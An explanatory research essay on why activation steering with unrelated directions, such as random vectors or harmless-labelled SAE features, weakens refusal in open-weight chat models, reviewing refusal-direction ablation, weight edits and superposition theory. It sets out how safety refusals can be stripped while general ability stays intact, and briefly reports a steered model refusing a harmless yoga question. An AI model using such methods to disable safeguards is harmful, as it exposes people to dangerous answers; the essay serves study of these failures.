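# Why unrelated directions in activation space interfere with refusal in language models

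## Refusal directions, steering vectors and how overlap is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. People use it to control tone, language, format and many other traits without retraining the model. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but steering towards a quite different trait can weaken those refusals. For example, in *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, with a direction labelled "Portuguese". The steering worked as intended, but it also turned the model's refusal of a harmful request into a harmful answer.

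Portuguese has no evident connection with harm or refusal, but it may still be connected with them inside a language model. Whether it is depends on what the activations are, how researchers find directions in them, and how large an overlap between two directions has to be to be meaningful.

### Steering, ablation and where the vectors come from

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position from its first layer to its last. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it:

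new h = h + a + m

Here h is the residual stream vector at one position, a is the output of the layer's attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 entries.

Since layers only add, anything that a researcher inserts halfway up stays in the sum and reaches every later layer, unless some layer happens to cancel it. Steering relies on this:

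h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v sets the direction of the push, and the number α sets its strength. A negative α reverses the direction. Researchers usually add the same vector at every token position in one layer, so a vector meant for Portuguese also reaches whatever later components produce refusals.

The commonest way to obtain v is to subtract one average from another:

v = (average h on texts of set A) − (average h on texts of set B)

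A difference-in-means vector is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a German vector made from pairs of German and English prompts. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a vector that points towards refusal. Averaging cancels random variation within each set but keeps every difference between the sets, including unintended ones. If the German prompts also happened to be shorter, part of the vector would be about length.

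Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. With r̂ for the direction r scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The term in brackets is the component of h along r̂, and subtracting it leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. Ablation has no strength parameter to tune. Unlike steering, it has no effect on an activation that has no component along r̂.

The "Portuguese" direction came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its job is to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

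ĥ = D f(E h + b) + c

The encoder E, with its offset b, scores every dictionary entry against h. The function f sets most of those scores to zero, and the decoder D, with its offset c, adds up the directions of the few entries that remain. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while keeping the number of active entries small. The dictionary has many more entries than h has dimensions because researchers suspect that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as directions that are not quite perpendicular. They call this superposition. An early SAE paper on language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), presented the method as a way to separate these features.

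Each column of D is one SAE feature, and adding that column to the residual stream is steering in the ordinary sense. People or language models usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, without testing what adding it to an unrelated conversation does.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard reference point for overlap with refusal. It covers 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

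They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed a candidate difference-in-means vector at every layer and at every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then scored the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and induced it when added, with little other change in behaviour. The refusal direction is therefore a difference in means that was selected for its effect on refusal.

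The researchers then ran two tests on new instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. With the direction ablated at every layer and position, they refused fewer and gave some unsafe answers. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions; one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, while ablating it gives evidence on whether it is necessary.

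Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent through a mathematically equivalent edit to the models' weights. They measured the harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) on 159 requests from a second test set, HarmBench.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
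| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The figures in the first two columns come from runs with each model's default system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. The prompt makes little difference for Qwen but a large one for Llama 2. With its safety instructions in place, the 70B Llama 2 model gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in twenty, even without the refusal direction. Something besides that direction can evidently support refusal, at least in the Llama 2 family.

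General ability barely changed. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, was the exception, with scores falling by 1.0 to 3.5 points. A model can therefore lose most of its refusals while the rest of its computation stays nearly intact, so lost refusals alone are not evidence of general damage.

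A smaller experiment on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, linked the refusal direction to text-based attacks. Harmful instructions produced activations that pointed strongly along the direction, and adding random strings to the end of the prompt did not change this. The experiment also tested a single adversarial suffix, a string optimised to defeat refusal, which brought the activations close to those of harmless instructions.

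Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and don't settle what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) complicated the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they found several directions within one model that each control refusal. Most studies of overlap still use Arditi's vector or one made by the same method.

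### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| |r|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites, regardless of their lengths. If v has length one, adding αv changes the component of h along the refusal direction by α cos(v, r). When α is positive, steering therefore pushes towards refusal if the cosine is positive and away from it if the cosine is negative. A study that reports only the size of the overlap leaves out which way the vector pushes.

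Whether a cosine is small enough to ignore depends on the number of dimensions. Random vectors often overlap a good deal in two or three dimensions, but almost never in thousands. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors as around 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If both vectors are scaled to length one and the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to one, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so a typical coordinate has size around 1/√d.

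The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is close to normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, as *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) derives. At d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The mean absolute cosine is √(2/π) times that, or about 0.012. About 95% of cosines fall between −0.031 and 0.031, which puts the vectors within two degrees of a right angle.

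These figures are the baseline for any reported overlap. In a model of this width, a cosine of 0.01 is typical of random directions. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, even though it looks small on a scale that runs to 1. The baseline is higher when a vector has been selected for its overlap. Among 1,000 random vectors, the one closest to the refusal line should have a cosine of about 0.05 by chance. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distributions of these extreme angles as well as the ordinary ones.

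Overlap above chance is also weaker evidence of a link between two vectors than it seems. The calculation of chance overlap assumes vectors that spread evenly over all directions, but activations vary far more along some directions than others. Two vectors made from activations may both lean towards the high-variance directions and so overlap above chance, whatever their subjects.

### Three meanings of "unrelated"

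Researchers describe a steering vector as unrelated to refusal in at least three senses. It may represent a different topic, as a vector for Portuguese does. It may be nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with no more overlap than expected by chance. Or it may be independent in effect, so that intervening on it does not change refusal. Interference is a lack of this third kind of independence, when an intervention aimed at one behaviour changes another.

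None of these properties guarantees the others, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose every activation is a pair of numbers (x, y), with harmful requests at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Later layers compute the score x − y, and the model refuses when the score is above 1. The difference-in-means vector r is (2, 0). It passes both of Arditi's tests. Adding it to a harmless request gives a score of 2, so the model refuses, and ablating it from a harmful request gives a score of 0, so the model answers.

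Suppose the vector v = (0, 1) represents Portuguese. It is unrelated to refusal in topic and exactly perpendicular to r. Adding 2v to the activation of a harmful request gives (2, 2), which scores 0, so the model complies. Ablating v would not have revealed this effect, because harmful requests have no y component to remove.

Now let w = (1, 1) and call it "formal tone". Its cosine with r is 0.71, a very large overlap by the standards of real models. Yet adding w to a harmful request gives (3, 1), ablating it gives (1, −1), and the score is 2 in both cases. Adding any other amount of w also leaves refusal unchanged.

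The names of v and w don't affect the arithmetic. If v and w had come from stories about people turning down invitations, their topic would be refusal, but v would still be perpendicular to r and w would still have no effect on the score. The example works because harmful and harmless requests differ along the x-axis, while the later layers read a direction 45 degrees away from it. A difference-in-means vector captures the difference along the x-axis but can miss the direction that the later layers read.

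Real models have thousands of dimensions and nonlinear layers, so such mismatches can arise in many more ways. Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can still affect each other under intervention, so they proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it when ablating either one leaves the model's use of the other almost unchanged in every layer. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors obtained by three different methods in two small models. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the vectors acted through parts of the network that overlapped by roughly 90%.

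### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the interference, and more than one may be true. The general-disturbance view is that any large enough push, whatever its direction, disrupts the computation that produces refusals. Korznikov and colleagues lean towards this view and point to nonlinear processing in the early and middle layers. The superposition view is that a model packs so many concepts into the same space that a push along a harmless one also reaches the refusal mechanism. Li and Kasneci (2026) state this view in one sentence of *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* A third explanation is that safety training may leave harmful requests with a thin refusal margin (the distance from a request's activation to the point where the model would start to comply) and let the first few words of a reply determine whether the model refuses. *Steering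 Externalities* (2026) reports that benign steering affects both the margin and those first few words. The fourth explanation is that the steering vectors themselves contain refusal content, which would fit the correlation that *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found between lost safety and overlap with the refusal direction.

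## How random and unrelated directions weaken refusal

The simplest test of the general-disturbance view is to add a random direction to a model's activations. A random direction has no topic and almost no overlap with the refusal direction. If adding one still makes the model answer harmful requests, neither the vector's topic nor close alignment with refusal can be the cause. Korznikov and colleagues ran this test at scale in *The Rogue Scalpel* (revised February 2026), and their results are the main evidence for the view.

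### Steering with random vectors

The experiments covered chat models from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1), with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model was tested on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which fall into ten categories of harm. Without steering, no model gave a harmful answer to any of them. The models always chose the most probable next token, so any harmful answer under steering was due to the steering vector rather than random sampling.

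Activations are much longer in some models and layers than in others, so the same α could be a violent push in one layer and a negligible one in another. The researchers therefore scaled it:

α = c μ

Here μ is the average length of the activations at the steered layer, and c sets the length of the added vector relative to μ. In the main runs, c was 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. These are large changes to the activations. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation it is added to, so by the Pythagorean theorem, adding one with c = 0.75 makes a typical activation 1.25 times as long. It also turns the activation by about 37 degrees.

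Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was harmful. It counted incoherent and repetitive answers as safe, so the harmful compliance rate covers only answers that made sense. To check the judge, the researchers took one answer it had flagged as harmful for each of the benchmark's 100 requests, all from Llama-3.1-8B under random steering, and compared its verdicts with human ones. Six of these answers were safe, which gives a precision of 94%. The other 94 were harmful, so for nearly every request, at least one random vector led the model to comply. At 94% precision, a measured rate of 4.6% would correspond to about 4.3%. The true rate could also be higher, because the check did not look for harmful answers that the judge had missed.

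For the main comparison, the researchers applied 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to the middle layer of each model and ran all 100 requests with each vector. They did the same with 1,000 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Random, Llama-3.1-8B | Random, Qwen2.5-7B | SAE features, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered layer | middle | middle | 19 |
| Strength c | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Harmful compliance rate | 4.6% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
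| Vectors that broke five or more refusals | 387 | 313 | 353 or 668 |

The averages hide large differences between requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors produced harmful answers to 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but to only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm. The vectors and their strength were the same in every category, so the effect must depend heavily on the request. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the effect as a rise in harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

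Separate runs compared steering strengths and layers on a single harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B reached a compliance rate of 18% at c = 2. Falcon3-7B's rate peaked at 3% at c = 0.75, then fell because stronger steering made its answers incoherent. Llama was most vulnerable at its middle layer and much less so at a layer two thirds of the way through.

### Steering with harmless SAE features

The SAE features came from a dictionary that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke at least one refusal, and the strongest broke 35. The most effective features had harmless labels, such as "brand identity", "providing a list of options" and "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility", so a developer screening features by label would have had no reason to reject them.

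The paper's text gives 353 as the number of features that broke five or more refusals, but a figure caption gives 668. The lower number is more plausible because it is close to the count of 387 for random vectors with the same average rate.

The equal averages on the full benchmark, 4.6% for both kinds of vector, probably understate the effect of SAE features, because the two kinds were added at different layers. The random vectors went into the middle layer, where the single-request runs had found Llama most vulnerable, while the SAE features went into layer 19 of 32. When the researchers used the same layer and strength for both on the single request, SAE features produced rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random vectors.

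Steering with the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public interface, at its default settings, also produced harmful answers. Some opened with a disclaimer and then complied, while others presented the harmful content as fiction. Both patterns suggest that the steered model still detected something wrong with the request, even though it no longer refused.

### The case for general disturbance

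Korznikov and colleagues argue that steering interferes with the process that forms a refusal. On their account, the model builds a refusal over its early and middle layers rather than storing it along one direction. Nonlinear steps in these layers identify the request as harmful and lead to a decision about how to reply. Steering in almost any direction can disrupt these steps.

This would explain three of their findings. The 30 most harmful SAE features had near-zero cosine similarity with the refusal direction, as expected if a vector can disrupt refusal without pointing away from it. A vector that broke refusal on one prompt often failed on others, because the effect of steering a nonlinear process depends on the input. Steering also had little effect in late layers, where the model would already have decided whether to refuse.

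Generic changes that don't target any particular direction may also be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists several, including noise in the model's weights or activations, hardware faults and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits).

Adding any large vector could also weaken refusal by shrinking the activation's original content. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) explains that Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale the residual stream to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward component. After a perpendicular push with c = 0.75, the activation is 1.25 times as long, so rescaling shrinks its original content to 1/1.25, or 80%, of its usual size. The next component then receives a weaker version of every signal in the activation, including any signal for refusal, whatever the direction of the push.

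But this shrinkage can explain only part of the results. It is the same for all vectors of a given length, whereas some SAE features broke dozens of refusals and others broke none.

At the strength used in the main runs, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This small loss doesn't rule out a general disturbance of the computation, because MMLU accuracy is less sensitive to one than the rate of harmful compliance is. The model started with no harmful answers, so every change from refusal to harmful compliance raised the rate. On MMLU, a push can turn wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse, and these changes cancel out. MMLU also needs only a short answer, while a reply to a harmful request runs to many tokens, each of which the vector can affect. Refusal may well be more fragile than knowledge, but the difference between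 4.6% harmful compliance and a 1% loss on MMLU doesn't establish it.

### Near-zero cosines

Korznikov and colleagues report that the 30 most harmful features have a mean cosine of 0.027 ± 0.021 with the refusal direction. They conclude that simple alignment cannot be the main mechanism. That is right if alignment means pointing mostly along the refusal line, since a cosine of 0.027 corresponds to an angle of more than 88 degrees.

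The average cosine of 0.027 is still higher than chance would give. If it is an average of absolute values, it is about twice the 0.012 expected by chance. If it is an average of signed values, it is far above the zero expected from 30 random vectors, but a positive cosine means a push towards refusal, so it can't explain why refusal weakens. The cosines of the seven strongest features, which the paper lists individually, are about what chance would give. They range from −0.022 to 0.024, with a mean absolute value of 0.013.

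Above-chance overlap in the other features would not prove much, because directions learned from activations can overlap that much for reasons unrelated to refusal. An average for the top 30 features alone also cannot show whether overlap and harm go together. A better test would compare those features with the 183 that broke no refusals. If both groups had the same cosines, that would be good evidence that overlap with this direction is irrelevant.

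Near-zero cosines rule out vectors that point nearly opposite to the refusal direction, but not weaker or less direct links. The test covers only one of the directions that may control refusal, and a vector perpendicular to it can still change what later layers compute. Vectors as long as these can also move an activation noticeably along the refusal direction, even at a tiny cosine.

### Poor transfer between requests

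Korznikov and colleagues found little sign that vectors that broke one refusal tended to break others. Such a tendency would be expected if all successful vectors worked by suppressing one refusal signal. They took the features that had broken at least one refusal in one category of harm and calculated how often those features broke a random refusal in another category. The probabilities were low and often close to the ordinary rate for the second category.

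This measure would miss a good deal of transfer. JailbreakBench has ten requests per category. At the 13% success rate that random vectors reached for fraud and deception, about 75% of vectors would overcome refusal on at least one of the ten requests if each refusal failed independently. Because this group contains 75% of all vectors, its average success rate elsewhere can be at most a third higher than the rate for all vectors, even if successful vectors have a great deal in common.

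The number of refusals that each vector broke is more informative. At an average rate of 4.6%, a typical vector breaks four or five of 100 refusals. If all vectors were equally effective and each refusal broke independently of the others, about 490 in 1,000 vectors would break five or more. The observed counts were lower, at 387 random vectors and, on the lower figure, 353 SAE features. The researchers treat these hundreds of vectors as a sign of widespread danger, but we would expect hundreds under these assumptions too.

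Under the same assumptions, however, only about nine SAE features in 1,000 would break no refusals, and practically none would break more than 15. In fact, 183 broke none and the strongest broke 35. Differences between requests cannot explain this spread, because every feature was tested on the same 100 requests. Some features must weaken refusal across many requests while others hardly affect it. A feature that succeeds on one request is therefore somewhat more likely to succeed on others, even though no feature works on most of them. Korznikov and colleagues also found that combined vectors transfer better than single ones, which hints that successful vectors share a component.

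Differing refusal margins could explain part of the remaining failure to transfer. If a vector moves every harmful request the same distance towards compliance, the model will comply only with requests whose margins are smaller than that distance. The vector would then seem to work only on particular requests, even though it acted on all of them in the same way. This explanation fits the large differences between categories.

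If all vectors weaken refusal through the same push, and requests differ only in how strong a push they withstand, then a vector that breaks a strong refusal should also break nearly all weaker ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that features that broke refusals in resistant categories were only slightly more likely than others to break refusals in easier categories. The data for resistant categories are limited, since a rate of 0.1% means about ten successes in 10,000 attempts. Even so, a shared push should produce a much stronger pattern, so part of the effect probably depends on the particular combination of vector and request, as the disturbance view holds.

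### Weak effects in late layers

The drop in late layers is equally consistent with steering disrupting a decision while the model is forming it and with steering pushing activations along a refusal-related direction. Vu and Nguyen computed a candidate refusal direction at each layer of six models and found that its strength grew through the early and middle layers, peaked at an intermediate depth and then declined slightly. If later components use the refusal signal from around that depth, a vector that alters the signal would also work best there. Whatever the explanation, a vector added near the end of the network has fewer layers left to affect.

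The evidence is narrow because the comparison of layers used one harmful request, and the late position was only two thirds of the way through the model. Korznikov and colleagues added SAE features at layer 19 of 32, which they also describe as about two thirds of the way through, yet these features broke as many refusals on average as random vectors in the middle layer. If the decision to refuse was largely complete by then, these harmless features must have changed it in some other way.

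### Random controls in other studies

Researchers often add random vectors as a control, to check that a steering effect comes from a vector's direction rather than its size. Several of these controls appear to contradict *The Rogue Scalpel*. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a direction that controls whether a model declines to answer. Random vectors of matching strength produced no clear systematic change in how often the model declined, which the paper cites as evidence that the effect depends on direction rather than size alone. But the control was run only once, so a change of a few percent could easily be mistaken for noise.

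Vu and Nguyen's method rotates activations within a plane that normally contains the refusal direction. As a control, they used a plane spanned by two random directions, and refusal barely changed in five of six models. The exception, Qwen2.5-3B, behaved erratically and often wrote incoherent text.

This control made much smaller changes to the activations. A rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane of rotation. For a random plane in d dimensions, that part holds on average 2/d of the activation's squared length. At d = 4,096, it is about 2.2% as long as the whole activation, so rotating it by 180 degrees moves the activation by about 4.4% of its length. Korznikov and colleagues moved Llama's activations by 75%, about 17 times as far. Vu and Nguyen repeated the rotation before every attention and feed-forward component, so the total disturbance was larger than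 one rotation suggests. The two results are compatible if refusals withstand small random changes and sometimes fail under large ones.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found a similar dependence on size when it added random vectors to GPT-2-XL, an older model without refusal training. Vectors about as long as an ordinary steering vector left the general character of the model's text unchanged, but much longer ones caused a noticeable shift. At equal length, a random vector also changed the output more than a vector for anger did. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, SAE features broke refusals more often than random vectors did. Given the GPT-2-XL result, random vectors should have broken them at least as often if only the size of the disturbance mattered. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the direction also matters.

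The most direct evidence that direction matters comes from Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They measured how sensitive a model's behaviour is to small changes in a steering vector v. For a target behaviour such as refusal, they chose a word with which the reply should begin and defined a loss:

L(v) = average of −log p(target word | request, v)

The loss is low when the steered model is likely to begin with that word. The matrix of second derivatives of L describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Across three models, four behaviours and three layers, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio ranged from 462 to 1,990. Two pushes of the same length in different directions can therefore have very different effects.

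Azizi and colleagues then steered with a difference-in-means vector that was supposed to strengthen refusal, but the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 78% to between 36% and 44% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62% to between 24% and 52% in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer. Next they removed the vector's components along the 15 directions of sharpest curvature. These components held only about 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so removing them barely changed its length or direction. Steering with the cleaned vector raised refusal above the unsteered rates, to between 88% and 98% in Qwen and between 74% and 76% in Llama.

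A nearly equal push had the opposite effect on refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any large disturbance weakens it. The results do, however, support a narrower version of the disturbance view. Azizi and colleagues argue that later layers amplify pushes along the sharp directions in ways that vary erratically from one input to the next. If random vectors act partly through these directions, that would help explain why a given random vector breaks some refusals and not others. On average, a random vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 15/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.4%, in a set of 15 directions. This share is smaller than in the difference-in-means vectors, but the random vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel* were very long.

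*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also traces the damage to specific components, in this case components of purpose-built steering vectors. Its method learns one direction for a given steering vector, and removing that direction from the vector preserves safety and most of the intended effect. The existence of such a direction implies that the loss of refusals does not come only from the size of the push.

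A simple way to test why a random vector weakens refusal would be to reverse its sign. If the vector works because one of its components points away from refusal, the opposite vector should strengthen refusal. If it works by general disturbance, the opposite vector should weaken refusal about as much. Korznikov and colleagues report no such comparison. For difference-in-means vectors, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that the sign of the overlap with the refusal direction usually predicted whether steering made attacks more or less successful. General disturbance would not produce that pattern.

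## The view that superposition causes the interference

Moving a model's activations the same distance in two different directions can have very different effects on refusal, so something must connect particular harmless directions to refusal. On the superposition view, this connection is a side effect of the model representing more features than it has dimensions. "Portuguese" and refusal could then interfere even if they were unrelated in meaning.

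### A network with more features than dimensions

The theory comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of networks small enough to understand completely. Each network compresses a list of n numbers into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list. Each number x_i stands for the strength of one feature. In the artificial training data, a feature is absent (zero) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

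h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and h corresponds to the residual stream. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises a weighted squared error, where I_i is the importance of feature i:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Writing out the recovered value of a single feature shows where interference enters:

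x′_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference. Every other active feature adds to the interference in proportion to the dot product of its direction with W_i, which equals their cosine similarity when both directions have length one.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like this:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

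The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this linear case, overlap never lowers their total, so the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. The ReLU makes overlap less harmful because it removes any interference that would push an absent feature below zero. A negative offset b_i lets the ReLU also remove small positive interference.

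This filtering works best when features are sparse, meaning usually absent. If five independent features are each active 10% of the time, two or more are active together only about 8% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The overlaps in a regular pentagon are substantial, with a cosine of 0.31 between neighbouring corners and −0.81 between the others.

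The ReLU filters out interference in features that should be off, but on a harmful request the refusal feature should be on. Adding αv to h changes the input to the ReLU for feature i by α(W_i · v). If this change is negative for the refusal feature, its activation falls and nothing offsets the drop. This seldom matters in ordinary use because sparse features seldom occur together, but steering forces one feature to be present on every prompt.

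Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Their model has no layers between h and the output, whereas a language model may have dozens.

### How many directions fit into 4,096 dimensions

Only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with d. The chance that two random vectors have a cosine larger in size than ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so an arrangement without any such pair must exist as long as

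N < exp(dε²/4)

At d = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with no cosine above 0.1, nearly seven times the number of dimensions. If the model can tolerate cosines up to 0.2, the number rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the width squares both numbers. These are minimums, because careful placement can do better than random placement.

Packing has a cost that no arrangement can avoid. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical result on ν vectors of length one in m dimensions, which says that the largest overlap among them is at least

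κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, κ is 0.0150. As ν grows, κ approaches 1/√m, or 0.0156, which is also the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors. The same formula is a lower limit on the root-mean-square overlap, so a model with far more features than dimensions cannot keep them further apart, on average, than random directions would be. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions, about 8.4 million here, can all have pairwise overlaps as small as κ.

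Superposition predicts small overlaps between harmless features and the refusal direction, such as a cosine of 0.015. But a random vector would have the same overlap with refusal in a model without superposition, where every feature had its own dimension, so superposition is not needed to explain why random vectors overlap with refusal. It does help explain why the model's own features do, since they could otherwise have been perpendicular to refusal.

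### Features that occur together and features that exclude each other

How often features occur together affects where a network puts them. Elhage and colleagues tested this in networks with two dimensions. Given two pairs of features that always occurred together, the network stored the members of each pair at right angles so that they did not interfere with each other. Two dimensions were too few to do this for three such pairs, so the network put the members of each pair side by side. In some runs, a pair merged into a single direction.

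The network represented features that never occurred together as opposite directions. Such a pair needs only one dimension, and the ReLU removes the interference when only one of the features is active. However, the network cannot represent both at once, because their contributions cancel.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, revised this account using real text. They trained a similar network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Related words formed clusters of overlapping directions, and the overlap helped because a passage that mentions "December" is more likely to mention "Christmas", so part of the signal for one can count towards the other. This clustering was clearest in narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. In a separate experiment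 with 12 artificial features, opposite pairs still appeared when the network had between 6 and 10 dimensions.

Refusing and complying largely exclude each other, so both versions of the theory suggest that a direction for compliance should have a negative cosine with refusal. A negative cosine would be poor evidence for superposition, though, because the rival explanations predict it too. Safety training that teaches a model to choose between refusing and complying could make the two directions oppose each other. A difference-in-means vector made from compliant and non-compliant replies would point away from refusal because of the texts used to make it. The theory's more distinctive claim is about features such as "Portuguese", which neither resemble refusal nor exclude it.

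### How thin the refusal margin would have to be

A simple calculation shows what small overlaps would need in order to break refusals. It is an illustration with assumed values, not a measurement. Take d = 4,096, an activation of length 1 and a random push of length 0.75. The shift along the refusal direction is then normally distributed with a standard deviation of

0.75 / √4,096 = 0.012

Suppose the model complies whenever the shift away from refusal exceeds the refusal margin. Random vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have an average failure rate of 4.6%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.69 standard deviations, or about 2% of the activation's length. If the margin were 10% of that length, the shift would have to exceed 8.5 standard deviations, and failures would almost never occur.

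Under the same assumptions, a less than threefold difference in margin can produce a 130-fold difference in harmful compliance. The 13% rate for requests about fraud implies a margin of 0.013, and the 0.1% rate for the most resistant categories implies a margin of 0.036.

Korznikov and colleagues varied the steering strength c on only one request, which allows a rough check. SAE features produced harmful answers 0.2% of the time at c = 0.5 and 1% of the time at c = 0.75, and random vectors reached 18% at c = 2. A margin of 0.027 would give 0.03%, 1% and 19% at those strengths. The 0.03% is too low, but the measured 0.2% represents only two features in 1,000. The agreement gives some support to the idea of a threshold, although it rests on one request and combines two kinds of vector that may have been added at different layers.

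A measured margin would be a better comparison for these figures, but suitable measurements are scarce. The nearest equivalent is in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), which plots the cosine between a refusal vector and the activations of one harmful and one benign prompt at each layer of a Gemma and a Llama model. The margin depends on the point between the two prompts at which the model would start to comply, and the plots don't show that point.

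The cosines of the most harmful SAE features are evidence against the simplest version of this account. A push of length 0.75 moves the activation by 0.02 along the refusal direction only if its cosine with that direction has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 0.026. None of the seven strongest features has a cosine that large, so their shift along this one direction cannot be why they interfere with refusal.

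A defender of superposition can reply that later layers also read refusal from other directions. That is plausible, but the margin would still have to be almost as thin. Even if a failure along any one of 100 independent directions were enough to break refusal, a 4.6% failure rate would imply a margin of only about 0.04 along each.

### Whether wider models suffer less interference

Overlaps between packed features shrink as 1/√m, where m is the model's width, so a push of the same relative strength should cause less interference in a wider model. If the margin stayed at 0.02, doubling the width to 8,192 would cut the failure rate in the illustration from 4.6% to 0.9%.

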